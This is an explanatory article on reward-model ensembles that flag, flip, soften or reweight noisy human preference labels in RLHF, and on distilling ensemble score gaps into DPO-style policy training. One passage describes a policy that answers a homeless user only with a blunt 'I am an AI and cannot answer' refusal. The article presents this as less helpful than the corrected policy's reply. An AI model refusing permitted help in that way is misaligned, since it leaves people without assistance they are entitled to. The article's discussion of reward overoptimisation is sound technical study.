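# Reward-model ensembles for better preference labels: accuracy gained and compute spent

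## Preference labels, reward models and ensembles

A reward-model ensemble is a group of neural networks that each score the quality of a language model's responses, together with a rule for combining the scores. Reward models are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method that Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes in three steps. Developers first teach a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human judgements of which of two responses is better and train a reward model to predict them. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its responses earn higher scores from the reward model.

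Preference labels can be unreliable, because annotators often disagree and some of their choices are mistakes. An ensemble can help check them. If several reward models, trained separately on the same labels, all score the rejected response higher than the chosen one, the label on that pair is suspect.

### From a conversation to a preference pair

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe how the AI company Anthropic gathered its early data. Crowd workers chatted with a model about any text-based task. At each turn, a worker saw two possible responses, chose the more helpful and honest one, and continued the conversation from it. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, reprint a typical example. A user wants help setting up an outdoor running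 routine. One response asks what kind of running interests the user; the other says "Sure" and asks what kind of program the user is looking for. The worker marked the first as better, though another worker could easily have chosen the second. The prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response make up a preference pair, and the worker's choice is its preference label.

For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), OpenAI collected preference labels faster by asking labellers to rank between four and nine responses to a prompt. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so each task yielded between 6 and 36 labels.

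Many interfaces also record how strongly the annotator prefers one side, but most training discards that information. Bai and colleagues left out comparisons marked with the weakest preference and weighted the rest equally. Lambert describes this reduction to "chosen" and "rejected" as the most common practice, and points out that the chosen response may also be wrong, only less so than the rejected one.

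### Wrong labels and near-ties

Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowd workers on about 63% of comparisons, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Ouyang and colleagues report 72.6 ± 1.5% agreement among the labellers who produced OpenAI's training data, and 77.3 ± 1.3% among a second group who produced none of it. Agreement was also low at first on a newer task, *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), which tests reward models on long research reports. Its annotators initially agreed 63% of the time and reached about 85% only after discussing their differences. The team discarded pairs on which the annotators still disagreed.

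Estimating an error rate from an agreement rate requires assumptions. Suppose every pair has one right answer, and two annotators each miss it independently with probability e. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability (1 − e)² + e². Agreement of 72.6% then implies that about 16% of labels are wrong, and 63% implies about 25%. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, mislabelled 25% of their pairs to imitate human disagreement, which matches the error rate implied by Anthropic's 63% agreement.

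Both assumptions are doubtful. Annotators make some of the same mistakes. Bai and colleagues noticed that workers often preferred responses containing web addresses that did not work. Two people who are both misled by a fake link agree, so their mistake does not lower the agreement rate.

Not every pair has a right answer. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated a total of 75 of their own comparisons after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They picked the same side 68.0% of the time. They did so in 73.9% of the 46 comparisons where they had first called one response much better, and in 58.6% of the 29 where they had called it slightly better. These groups are small, so the difference between them could be partly luck. Still, if people cannot reproduce their slight preferences much better than chance, there is often no stable answer for a correction to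 recover.

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied why annotators disagree, using two datasets with several annotators per pair. Annotators had opposing preferences on 39% of pairs in the first dataset and 24% in the second. The researchers read samples of the disagreements by hand and found that matters such as length, technical level or an ambiguous prompt influenced over 75% of them. Errors in the responses, which one annotator may overlook, contributed to 14% of the sampled disagreements in the first dataset and 24% in the second.

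The choice of annotators also matters. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) examined 2,885 pairs on which two crowd workers agreed with each other and two screened experts agreed with each other. The two groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of these pairs. Jha treats this figure as a lower bound because requiring agreement within each group selects easier pairs. An ensemble trained on the crowd's labels would most likely repeat the crowd's choice where the groups disagreed, however many models it has.

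A label is wrong only relative to some standard, and a near-tie is a pair for which that standard yields no clear winner. Reversing a wrong label corrects it, but reversing the label on a near-tie replaces one arbitrary label with another. The data pipeline in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) filters out logically inconsistent annotations as errors, but keeps and models cases where annotators agree on which response is better and differ only over how bad the other one is.

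### From labels to scores

A reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, r, for a prompt and response. The Bradley-Terry model, an older statistical model of paired comparisons, turns two such scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 2 gives 0.88. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change it.

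For a labelled pair, call the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's score the score gap, d. Training minimises the average over all pairs of

loss = −log σ(d)

which is small when the chosen response has a clear lead. A reward model that already scores a pair correctly by 2 points incurs a loss of 0.13. Reverse the label, and the same scores give d = −2 and a loss of 2.13. The slope of the loss, which sets how hard the pair pushes on the model's weights, rises from 0.12 to 0.88. A mislabelled pair can thus push about seven times as hard as a correct one, in the wrong direction.

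A model trained on many noisy labels can label comparisons more accurately than the individual annotators, and the case for relabelling rests on this possibility. On about 320 test comparisons, Bai and colleagues' largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowd workers did, although crowd workers had supplied its dialogue labels.

### Training a policy against a score

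The policy is the language model that developers are training to produce preferred responses. The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses to a prompt and returns the one with the highest score, without changing the policy's weights. Reinforcement learning changes the weights over many small steps so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model, so any error in the labels directly affects the policy.

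KL distance measures how far the policy's distribution of responses has moved from its starting point. In reinforcement learning, developers often subtract a multiple of it from the reward to keep the policy from drifting. For best-of-n, the KL distance is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.8 for n = 16 and 8.4 for n = 12,500.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that as they optimised a policy against a learned reward, true quality first rose and then fell while the learned score kept rising. This is called overoptimisation. It happens partly because the top-scoring response out of thousands is likely to be one that the reward model overrates.

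### Five models score one pair

The members of an ensemble don't have to differ much. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on identical data and varied only the random seed, which changes the starting values of the scoring layer and the order of the training examples. Here is an invented pair with the scores that five such models might give it.

| Model | Chosen response | Rejected response | Score gap |
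|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 2.0 | −0.8 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 1.6 | −1.2 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.8 | +0.3 |
| 4 | −0.5 | 0.9 | −1.4 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 1.7 | −0.9 |

The mean gap is −4.0 / 5 = −0.8. Wang and colleagues call this the preference strength, and a negative value means that the ensemble's average preference is the opposite of the label. The disagreement between models is the standard deviation of the gaps, which is the square root of their average squared distance from the mean, or √(1.74 / 5) ≈ 0.59. Using gaps removes any constant offset between models, such as model 4's consistently lower scores, but it does not remove differences of scale, so a model with unusually spread-out scores will dominate the mean.

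With these two numbers in hand, a developer has several options for the label.

- Keep it. A mean gap well above zero gives no reason to intervene.
- Flip it, so that the rejected response becomes the chosen one. Four of the five models favour that here.
- Soften it, replacing certainty with a probability. If α is the estimated chance that the label is wrong, the loss becomes −[(1 − α) log σ(d) + α log σ(−d)], and the reward model no longer gains from pushing the gap ever wider. The choice of α takes some thought. Applying the sigmoid to the mean gap of −0.8 gives the original label a probability of 0.31, whereas counting votes gives it 0.20. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses vote counts, including votes from ten reward models on one dataset.
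- Change the pair's influence. A weight multiplies its loss. A margin m changes the loss to −log σ(d − m), which demands a wider gap on clear pairs and a narrower one on doubtful pairs. Meta took its margins for Llama 2 from human ratings and, as Lambert recounts, dropped the term for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains. An ensemble's mean gap can stand in for the human rating.
- Drop the pair from the dataset.
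- Send it to a person. This is the expensive choice, and it suits pairs on which the models contradict one another. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a dataset that people and language models curated together, reports that human guidance brought the models' labels closer to verified human ones.

### Labelling once or rewarding throughout

All these operations happen before training, on responses that already exist. Wang and colleagues used ten reward models in this way to correct a dialogue dataset. Coste and colleagues instead used their five reward models to supply the reward itself, scoring every new response during best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning. They tried the mean of the five scores, the lowest score, and the mean minus a penalty proportional to the variance.

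An ensemble carries different risks when it labels a fixed dataset than when it supplies the reward for training a policy. The dataset does not change in response to the ensemble's errors, but training moves a policy towards responses the ensemble overrates. Using the lowest score from any member as the reward helps prevent this, because only one member has to score a bad response low. Low scores are not as safe in labelling, because scoring one response in a pair too low favours the other. The compute also differs, since a labelling ensemble scores each pair once, while a reward ensemble scores every response the policy samples. Much of the evidence on ensemble size comes from reward ensembles and applies only partly to labelling.

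Experiments on both uses measure success in three ways. The first is accuracy on held-out pairs, which is the share of unseen labels that a reward model predicts correctly. Ouyang and colleagues' reward models reached 72.4% on labellers from their training data and 69.6% on labellers outside it. Noise in the test labels limits this accuracy. If 16% of them are wrong, a perfect judge scores 84%, and a model that scores higher has learned the annotators' mistakes.

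Win rate is the share of comparisons in which a human or model judge prefers the trained policy's response to a baseline's. It is closer to what developers want, but it also depends on everything else in the training run.

In a gold-reward setup, researchers replace the human judge with a larger reward model and treat its scores as the truth. Gao and colleagues used a gold model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 comparisons, then trained reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. This makes measurement inexpensive and lets researchers set the amount of label noise exactly. It also makes the problem simpler than it is with people, because their gold model always marked the higher-scoring response as better, however small the difference.

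## Ten reward models used to correct a dialogue dataset

In January 2024, Wang and colleagues looked for wrong labels in HH-RLHF, the public dataset in which Anthropic's crowd workers had compared responses for helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained ten reward models from the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, using the same pairs in a different random order for each. All ten models then scored every pair, and the team used the mean gap between the two responses' scores to decide what to do with each label.

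Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for hh-rlhf-strength-cleaned*, published with the scores, lists 151,000 training pairs and 17,000 validation pairs. About 25% of the training pairs had a negative mean gap, meaning that the ensemble's scores contradicted their labels even though it had been trained on them. The conference version of the work, *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), applied the same procedure to OpenAI's summarisation data, where the scores contradicted about 15% of the labels. Some contradicted labels are right and some wrong labels have a positive gap, so these shares are not error rates.

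Three of the team's examples show the range of scores.

| Prompt | Chosen response | Rejected response | Mean gap | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How to study efficiently for a test | "That's a tough one." | A paragraph of study advice | −5.86 | 0.75 |
| Help with an outdoor running routine | Asks what kind of running | Asks what kind of program | 0.0027 | 0.22 |
| A singer's home address | Refuses | Gives an address | 9.16 | 0.99 |

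The first label looks clearly wrong, and the third is clearly right. In both cases the standard deviation is small relative to the mean, so any one of the ten models would almost certainly have given the same result alone. For the running routine, the standard deviation is about eighty times the mean, so the sign of the mean is due to chance.

The models disagreed most on pairs with extreme mean gaps, not on the doubtful pairs. When the team sorted the training pairs by mean gap and divided them into twenty groups, the standard deviation was steady in the middle and rose towards both ends. Wang and colleagues suggest that models have difficulty agreeing on strong preferences and serious errors. Differences of scale may also contribute. If one model's scores are spread 10% wider than another's, its gap on the address pair will also be 10% wider, and in both of the clear examples above the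 standard deviation is only 11% to 13% of the mean. Such variation is no reason to doubt which response is better. The team's corrections all use the mean rather than the standard deviation.

### What GPT-4 made of the rejected labels

To check whether the rejected labels were really wrong, the team had GPT-4 label the validation pairs, sorted those pairs by mean gap and divided them into groups of 500. GPT-4 agreed with 95.6% of the original labels in the group with the highest mean gap, 54.4% in the group nearest zero and 16.4% in the group with the lowest mean gap.

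If a share *a* of the labels in a group is correct, flipping them all leaves a share 1 − *a* correct, a change of 1 − 2*a*. Flipping therefore helps only when more than half of the group's labels are wrong.

| Group of 500 validation pairs | Labels matching GPT-4 | Matching after flipping all 500 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest mean gap | 82 | 418 | +336 |
| Nearest zero | 272 | 228 | −44 |
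| Highest mean gap | 478 | 22 | −456 |

When the mean gap is zero, the original labels are still right slightly more often than not, so flipping labels improves accuracy only when the mean is somewhat below zero. Flipping every pair with a negative mean would therefore reverse some labels that were probably right. In their main comparisons, the team flipped only the 10% of pairs with the lowest means.

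The 16.4% figure covers only the 500 pairs with the most suspect labels, about 3% of the validation set. The rest of the lowest 10% must contain a larger share of correct labels. Even among the 500, flipping every label spoils 82 that are correct according to GPT-4.

The mean gap, passed through a sigmoid, also seems usable as a probability. The groups' means ran from roughly −2 to 4, which the sigmoid converts to 0.12 and 0.98. These are not far from GPT-4's agreement of 0.164 in the lowest group and 0.956 in the highest.

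### Training on one tenth at a time

Wang and colleagues next sorted the training pairs by mean gap, split them into ten equal parts of about 15,000 pairs, and trained a new reward model on each part. On the validation set, the models trained on the two lowest parts did worse than random guessing, and those trained on the next two were about 50% accurate. The models trained on the other six learned useful preferences, although the highest part did not produce the best model.

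The team reads the below-chance results as evidence that the lowest-ranked labels are wrong, but this evidence is weaker than it seems, because selecting the lowest-ranked pairs would produce the same pattern even if every label were right. Suppose workers preferred the longer response in 75% of pairs and had good reasons for preferring the shorter one in the other 25%. The ten models would learn to favour length, and the pairs with short winners would rank lowest. A new model trained only on those pairs would learn to favour brevity and score below chance on a validation set where longer responses usually win.

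Flipping the labels in the two lowest tenths raised the accuracy of models trained on them to roughly that of models trained on normal data. Symmetry explains most of this gain. Reversing every label changes the loss from −log σ(d) to −log σ(−d), so a reward model with all its scores multiplied by −1 fits the reversed labels exactly as well as the original model fitted the original ones. If a model trained on one tenth is 38% accurate, a model trained on the same tenth with flipped labels should be about 62% accurate. The experiment confirms that these pairs contain a consistent pattern, which the ensemble had already found by ranking them.

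Experiments on the full dataset are more informative because they mix suspect labels with good ones. When the team flipped the lowest-ranked 10% of labels and left the rest unchanged, validation accuracy rose faster than in ordinary training and did not fall later. The team also built training sets by gradually adding data from either end of the ranking. A model that started with the weakest labels needed a large amount of good data to recover. When the team started with the strongest labels and stopped before the suspect ones, accuracy held steady however long training continued.

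### Soft labels

Unlike flipping, a soft label can account for uncertainty about whether the original label is right. If p is the probability that it is right, the soft-label loss is −[p log σ(d) + (1 − p) log σ(−d)], so p = 1 gives ordinary training and p = 0 is equivalent to flipping the label. In the conference version, Wang and colleagues set p = σ(μ), where μ is the ensemble's mean gap. This gives the study-advice label a 0.3% probability of being right, the running label 50.1% and the address label 99.99%.

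With this choice of p, the loss is smallest when σ(d) = σ(μ), that is, when the new model's gap equals the ensemble's mean gap. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses changes the sign of both d and μ but leaves the loss unchanged. The human label therefore affects the new model only through its earlier effect on the ten reward models. This is distillation, which means training one network to reproduce the outputs of others. It passes on both what the ensemble got right and the mistakes its members share.

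Soft labels also helped at the top of the ranking. Without them, training loss on the tenth of the data with the strongest preferences fell quickly towards zero while validation loss rose, which the researchers attribute to simple surface patterns in easy pairs. They tried a fixed soft label of 0.8. With that target, the loss reaches its minimum of 0.50 at a score gap of log 4, or about 1.4, so widening the gap further does not reduce the loss. Accuracy improved early in training but declined later, and the label σ(μ) worked better than the fixed value. Near the middle of the ranking, a fixed soft label of 0.7 made almost no difference.

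In one of the paper's formulas, α is the weight on the reversed label, and in another it is the weight on the original label, so anyone copying these settings should check which weight α refers to. A value of 0.8 for the strongest pairs makes sense only as a weight on the original label.

### The margin, and a misprint

The third correction uses the mean gap μ as a margin. Both versions of the paper print the loss as

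loss = −[log σ(d) − μ]

This formula cannot have the effect the team describes. The ensemble fixes μ before the new model starts training, so subtracting it inside the bracket only adds a constant to the loss. This leaves the gradient unchanged, so training should proceed as it would without a margin. But the runs with a margin behaved differently from ordinary training, so the team's code presumably computed something else.

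The intended formula is almost certainly the one from Llama 2, which the team cites as its basis. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) prints it with the margin μ inside the sigmoid, as −log σ(d − μ), where d is the new model's score for the preferred response minus its score for the rejected one. Training pushes this gap wider with strength σ(μ − d). For a pair that the new model already scores correctly by 2 points, the push is 0.12 with no margin and 0.88 with a margin of 4, so the model keeps widening the gap on clear pairs. For a suspect label with μ = −2 and d = −2, the margin lowers the push from 0.88 to 0.5.

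However, training still pushes the model toward the labelled preference, so a margin can weaken the influence of a wrong label but never reverse it. This fits the training results. Wang and colleagues found that the margin improved accuracy on almost all kinds of pairs, but accuracy still slipped in the later stages because the model kept learning from the wrong labels.

Afsharrad and colleagues object to margins and soft labels more generally. They consider these ad hoc changes to a loss designed for yes-or-no comparisons, which don't model how annotators decide that one response is "slightly" or "significantly" better. Llama 2's developers, for example, chose its margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 by hand. The method Afsharrad and colleagues propose instead learns from graded human judgements how large a score gap corresponds to each grade. It predicted the strength of held-out preferences to within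 one grade about 85% of the time.

An ensemble margin doesn't have to be set by hand or derived from graded judgements, but its scale depends arbitrarily on how long the reward models are trained. As training continued, most of the probabilities predicted by the team's models moved close to 0 or 1. Training the ten models for longer would therefore produce larger margins and more confident soft labels from the same human judgements.

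### Three validation sets

The original validation labels contain the same kinds of mistakes as the training labels, so the team measured accuracy against the original labels, against GPT-4's labels, and on the subset of pairs where the two agree. Accuracy was mostly between 66% and 71% on the first two measures and around 80% on the third, which leaves out the contested pairs.

With ordinary training, accuracy on the original labels peaked at about 4,500 steps, higher than in any of the runs with flipped or softened labels, and then declined. On the two sets that GPT-4 had checked, ordinary training had no such advantage at its peak, and its accuracy declined there too. Accuracy in the runs with flipped or softened labels stayed steady on all three sets.

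Wang and colleagues conclude that the uncorrected model had learned the noise, but a model can learn only noise that follows a pattern. Training on other pairs can't help it predict a worker's slip of the finger on a validation pair. A model that gains accuracy on the original labels but not on GPT-4's must have learned something that the crowd workers do consistently and GPT-4 does not. This might be a shared mistake, such as trusting fake links, or a real preference that GPT-4 lacks. The validation curves look the same whether the correction removes a mistake, which improves the reward model, or a real preference, which makes it worse.

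The agreed subset is the most persuasive of the three because its labels don't depend on the crowd or GPT-4 alone. On that subset, correction helped mainly by preventing accuracy from declining with further training. With ordinary training, the decline began around the time the model started seeing the same pairs again, since one pass through the 151,000 pairs takes about 4,700 steps at 32 pairs per step. A developer can therefore avoid much of the decline without an ensemble by stopping after one pass.

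### Effect on the trained policy

A steadier reward model is useful only if it leads to a better policy, so the team trained policies with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual RLHF algorithm. They left out the KL penalty so that instability in the reward would show. The KL distance rose sharply and fluctuated late in training with the uncorrected reward model and the one that used only a margin, but it grew linearly with reward models trained on flipped or softened labels.

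GPT-4-turbo then compared each policy with one trained with the uncorrected reward model, on 100 test prompts per task. The conference version gives these counts of wins, ties and losses.

| Correction to the reward model's training | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipping | 66 / 24 / 10 | 20 / 60 / 20 | 53 / 5 / 42 |
| Margin | 22 / 72 / 6 | 21 / 58 / 21 | 65 / 10 / 25 |
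| Flipping and margin | 59 / 35 / 6 | 28 / 56 / 16 | 67 / 8 / 25 |
| Soft label σ(μ) | 69 / 24 / 7 | 24 / 60 / 16 | 64 / 8 / 28 |

The gains in harmlessness are far too large to be due to chance. An overtrained baseline does not explain them either, because the team took every reward model from the end of its first pass through the data, when the one trained on uncorrected data was near its best.

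There is little evidence that either method improved helpfulness. Flipping alone produced as many losses as wins. The soft label had 24 wins and 16 losses, but a fair coin tossed 40 times would give a split at least that uneven more than a quarter of the time.

The researchers suggest that labels on harmful prompts were noisier to begin with, which would have left more errors to correct. The results on the summary dataset fit this explanation, because the ensemble rejected fewer labels there and flipping labels helped less than the margin did. The researchers also suspect that learning to be harmless conflicts with learning to be helpful.

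The way GPT-4 judged the responses may have contributed. For both sets of dialogue prompts, the team instructed it to choose the more helpful and more harmless response, and told it that a harmless response should show empathy and respect. In one of the team's examples, a homeless user wants to live in a Walmart. The policy from the uncorrected reward model replied only that it was an AI and could not answer. The policy from the corrected one advised against staying in a shop without permission and suggested local organisations that help with housing. Neither reply is dangerous, but the second is kinder and more useful. Some of the 69 wins for harmlessness may likewise be wins over blunt refusals.

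On two public tests with more general questions, every correction improved scores slightly. On MT-Bench, which is scored out of ten, the baseline policy got 5.82 and the corrected policies got between 6.11 and 6.32. On Arena-Hard, where 50 means equal to the baseline, the corrected policies scored between 52.0 and 55.3. Combining flipping with the margin did worse on Arena-Hard than flipping alone. The corrected policies also wrote answers that were 5% to 14% longer, and AI judges may prefer longer answers even when they are no better.

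### Judging one's own training data

The design's biggest weakness is that the ten models judged pairs they had already trained on. Every training step on a pair pushes the score gap towards the label, even if the label is wrong. With enough passes through the data, a large network can memorise nearly all its labels, and even obviously wrong ones then rarely produce a negative gap. The method works only because the team stopped training early enough to avoid this.

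The size of the effect is uncertain, but two of the team's figures allow a rough estimate. The ensemble rejected 25% of the training labels and so agreed with 75%, whereas single reward models agreed with about 70% of the validation labels, which they had not seen. If memorisation caused the whole difference, about one label in twenty was kept because the models had trained on it, but averaging ten models probably accounts for some of the difference.

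Training on a wrong label biases the ensemble toward agreeing with it. The ensemble will therefore miss some errors, but a label it still disagrees with after training on it is more suspect. The bias affects soft labels more than flips, since σ(μ) will be too close to 1 for pairs whose gaps training has inflated. GPT-4's check does not measure this bias, because it used validation pairs, which the models had not trained on, while all the corrections were to training pairs.

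Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, did check training pairs. They took 512 pairs from HH-RLHF, scored them with a single reward model trained on that data, and asked GPT-4 to judge each pair twelve times. GPT-4 agreed with fewer than half the labels in the fifth of pairs with the smallest score gaps, and with 83% in the fifth with the largest. The trend therefore also holds for pairs the model was trained on. The 83% is lower than the 95.6% that Wang and colleagues found, partly because it covers the top fifth of the data rather than the top 3%. Lin and colleagues also ignored the sign of the gap, so their top group can include pairs where the model scored the rejected response well above the chosen one.

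A developer can avoid the problem by scoring each pair only with models that weren't trained on it. For example, the developer can split the dataset into halves, train ten models on each half, and use each ten to score the other half. Twenty runs on half the data take about as much compute as ten runs on all of it, and every pair still gets ten scores, but each model trains on half as many examples. Alternatively, the developer can divide the data into five parts and, for each part, train two models on the other four. Each model then trains on 80% of the examples, but each pair gets only two scores.

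Scoring unseen pairs prevents memorisation, but models trained on either half will still pick up any mistake that workers make consistently.

### One referee, and always ten models

Wang and colleagues used GPT-4 to check the labels, produce two of the three validation sets and judge the policies. If GPT-4 shares a bias with the reward models, such as one toward fuller answers, it will approve label flips that introduce that bias and then prefer the policies trained on them. In the policy evaluations, GPT-4 agreed with people 91% of the time, close to the 93% agreement among the human annotators. This is reassuring about the win rates, but less so about the disputed training labels, because disputed cases are harder to judge. The team describes its evaluation as incomplete and not fully rigorous.

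The number of models is the other unexamined choice. The January paper uses ten throughout, including in its appendices, and never compares ten with five or with one. The conference version lists the extra computation among its limitations, but without a comparison, readers can't tell how much benefit it brought.

The example pairs suggest that the ensemble may not have improved label flipping much. One model was enough to reject the study-advice label. Additional models change the decision mostly on pairs whose mean gap is near zero and small compared with the disagreement between models. About half the labels on those pairs are right, so flipping them gains or loses very little. Soft labels and margins stand to benefit more because they use the size of the gap as well as its sign.

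Testing this would take little compute because the released dataset lists each model's score for every response. Anyone can average the first two, three or five models' scores and count how many decisions change. The validation pairs include GPT-4's labels, which would show whether the changes were improvements. The team's code repository, GitHub's *MOSS-RLHF* (2023), has the reward-model training code for anyone who wants to retrain on the results.

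### Later work

Several later methods also score labels by their gaps but train only one model. Lin and colleagues rank pairs by the size of a single model's gap and drop those with the smallest. They report better reward models and policies with three different base models, and found that the better data could make up for the smaller quantity. However, they measured the reward models' improvement by "calibrated accuracy", which they compute from the models' own score gaps, so a model can raise it by becoming more confident without becoming more accurate.

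The paper's theoretical argument is also open to question. It compares the loss from a single label with the loss from averaging over many annotators, and concludes that the two are closer for pairs with large gaps. For one pair with gap d, the squared difference between these losses is (1 − σ(d))²d². The derivation averages the two factors separately, although both depend on d. Their product is zero for a perfect tie, rises to a maximum at a gap of about 1.3, and then falls. So by this measure, a single label is not most misleading for near-ties, although they teach a model little.

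Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DORM*, build on the finding that groups of pairs differ in value, and assign each training example a weight. They replace the ten models with dropout, which switches off random parts of one network so that repeated passes give different scores. The starting weight is

w = exp(u − γq)

where u is the variance of the scores, q measures how far their mean lies from the human label, and γ sets the balance between the two. A confident contradiction of the label lowers the weight, as one would expect. Uncertainty raises it, on the theory that a model has most to learn where it is unsure. This uses the spread of the scores, which Wang and colleagues measured and then left aside. A second stage adjusts the weights to improve results on a trusted validation set.

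The resulting 12-billion-parameter model, trained on 50,000 examples, scored 90.5% on RewardBench, a public test of reward models. An 8-billion-parameter competitor trained on at least ten times as much data scored 90.4%. The two models differ in size, starting network and data, so the result cannot be attributed to the weighting alone.

*APLOT* (2025) instead computes the margin from how similar the two responses are in meaning and the gap between their predicted rewards. This concentrates training on difficult pairs, whereas the ensemble margin is largest for easy ones. The paper reports higher accuracy and faster convergence with little extra computation during training.

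A more basic challenge is that a rejected label may reflect real disagreement rather than a mistake. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses datasets that record how many people voted for each response, and aims to preserve split votes. If 60% of people prefer response A, a single reward model can only rank A first, as though everyone agreed, and the squared error in its predicted vote is (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16. An ensemble of eight in which five favour A predicts 62.5%, with a squared error of less than 0.001. In the paper's experiments, eight fairly weak models matched the recorded votes more closely than any single model of this kind could.

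HH-RLHF has only one label per pair, so there is no way to tell from the dataset whether a rejected label was a mistake or a sincere minority view. The study-advice label is surely a mistake. But where 40% of people would have made the same choice as the worker, flipping the label replaces a minority view with the majority's and leaves no record of the disagreement.

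## Five reward models as teachers for a policy

Wang and colleagues used their ensemble to correct labels, trained a new reward model on the result, and then trained a policy. In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) train the policy directly on the score gaps of one or more reward models instead of on human labels. Their method was motivated by a weakness of DPO.

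### Why DPO's implied rewards grow without limit

DPO rests on a result from reinforcement learning. Suppose training maximises a reward r minus β times the KL distance from the starting policy π_ref. The best possible policy π then satisfies

r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

where x is the prompt, y is a response and Z(x) depends only on the prompt. Read backwards, the formula assigns an implied reward to any policy. The more likely the policy has made a response since the start of training, the higher that response's implied reward. For two responses to the same prompt, Z(x) cancels, which leaves an implied score gap between the chosen response y_w and the rejected response y_l:

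h = β log [π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log [π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)]

DPO loss = −log σ(h)

This is the ordinary reward-model loss with h in place of d. A wider gap always lowers it, to 0.007 at a gap of 5 and 0.00005 at a gap of 10. Conflicting labels would stop the gap from growing. If ten people compared the same two responses and seven preferred the first, the loss would be smallest where σ(h) = 0.7, at a gap of about 0.85. But most datasets have one label per pair, and most responses appear in only one pair, so there are usually no conflicting labels to limit the gap.

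Fisch and colleagues prove this for a simplified case in which no response appears in two pairs and the policy has a separate parameter for each response. Every policy that minimises the DPO loss then has an infinite gap on every pair, whatever the value of β. This means β, which is meant to keep the policy near its starting point, only slows its movement away. A near-tie gets the same infinite gap as an obvious choice, and a wrong label produces an infinite gap in the wrong direction.

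The gap becomes infinite when the rejected response's probability falls to zero, as long as the chosen response's probability stays above zero. A policy can therefore minimise the loss while giving almost all its probability to text that appears nowhere in the data. Fisch and colleagues give the example of a policy that ignores word order and learns only how often to use each word. Suppose the chosen response is "the cat sat" and the rejected one is "the dog sat". Training raises the probability of "cat", lowers that of "dog" and leaves the other words alone. After enough steps, the policy writes "cat cat cat", and the probability of "the cat sat" approaches zero.

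### Replacing the label with a score gap

The remedy is to give the policy a finite target. Let g be a reward model's score gap. The distillation loss is

loss = (g − h)²

and it is smallest when the policy's implied gap equals the reward model's gap. As with the ensemble's soft labels, the human label matters only through its earlier effect on the reward model. A developer can compute all the scores once, before policy training begins.

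The invented pair from the first section had a mean gap of −0.8 across five reward models. DPO would push h upwards without limit because the label favours the chosen response. Distillation from the mean would stop when h reached −0.8, which both reverses and softens the label. β has a lasting effect here because it determines how far the policy must move to reach that target. The policy must make the rejected response 2.2 times as likely, relative to the chosen one, as it was at the start if β = 1, and about 3,000 times as likely if β = 0.1.

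Identity preference optimisation (IPO), an earlier attempt to regularise DPO, also uses a squared loss but sets the same target gap for every pair. These targets can conflict. With a target of one unit, if B beats A and C beats B, IPO separates A and C by two units. Adding the consistent label that C beats A shrinks that separation to 1.33, because the target for the new pair is also one. A reward model computes all three gaps from the same three scores, so the gap between A and C always equals the sum of the other two.

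Distillation gives the same policy as reinforcement learning when it uses the true reward and the data cover every possible response. Real datasets contain only a few responses per prompt, so this equivalence isn't guaranteed. Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025) point out in *C-3DPO* that the loss fixes only the ratio between two responses' probabilities. In their example, the policy starts with probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01, and the target ratio is 20. Probabilities of 0.4 and 0.02 meet this target, but so do 0.001 and 0.00005. (The paper prints 0.0002 for the last figure, which would make the ratio 5.) A finite target therefore stops the ratio from growing without limit, but both responses can still become very unlikely.

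### Choosing among five teachers

A single reward model may be a poor teacher, so Fisch and colleagues extend the method to a set of reward models.

1. Train several reward models, each a plausible account of what people prefer. If the set is too small, it may contain no good model. If it is too varied, some member will object to any change in the policy.
2. Score both responses in every pair with every model.
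3. For each small batch of pairs, compute the distillation loss separately against each model, and keep only the lowest of these losses.
4. Add a penalty, γ times the KL distance from the starting policy, and update the policy.

The penalty is the average of log(π_ref/π) over responses sampled from the starting policy. It becomes large when the new policy almost never produces a response that the starting policy produced often, so it discourages the collapse that distillation alone permits. In the team's training runs, the probability of the chosen responses fell less when the penalty was added.

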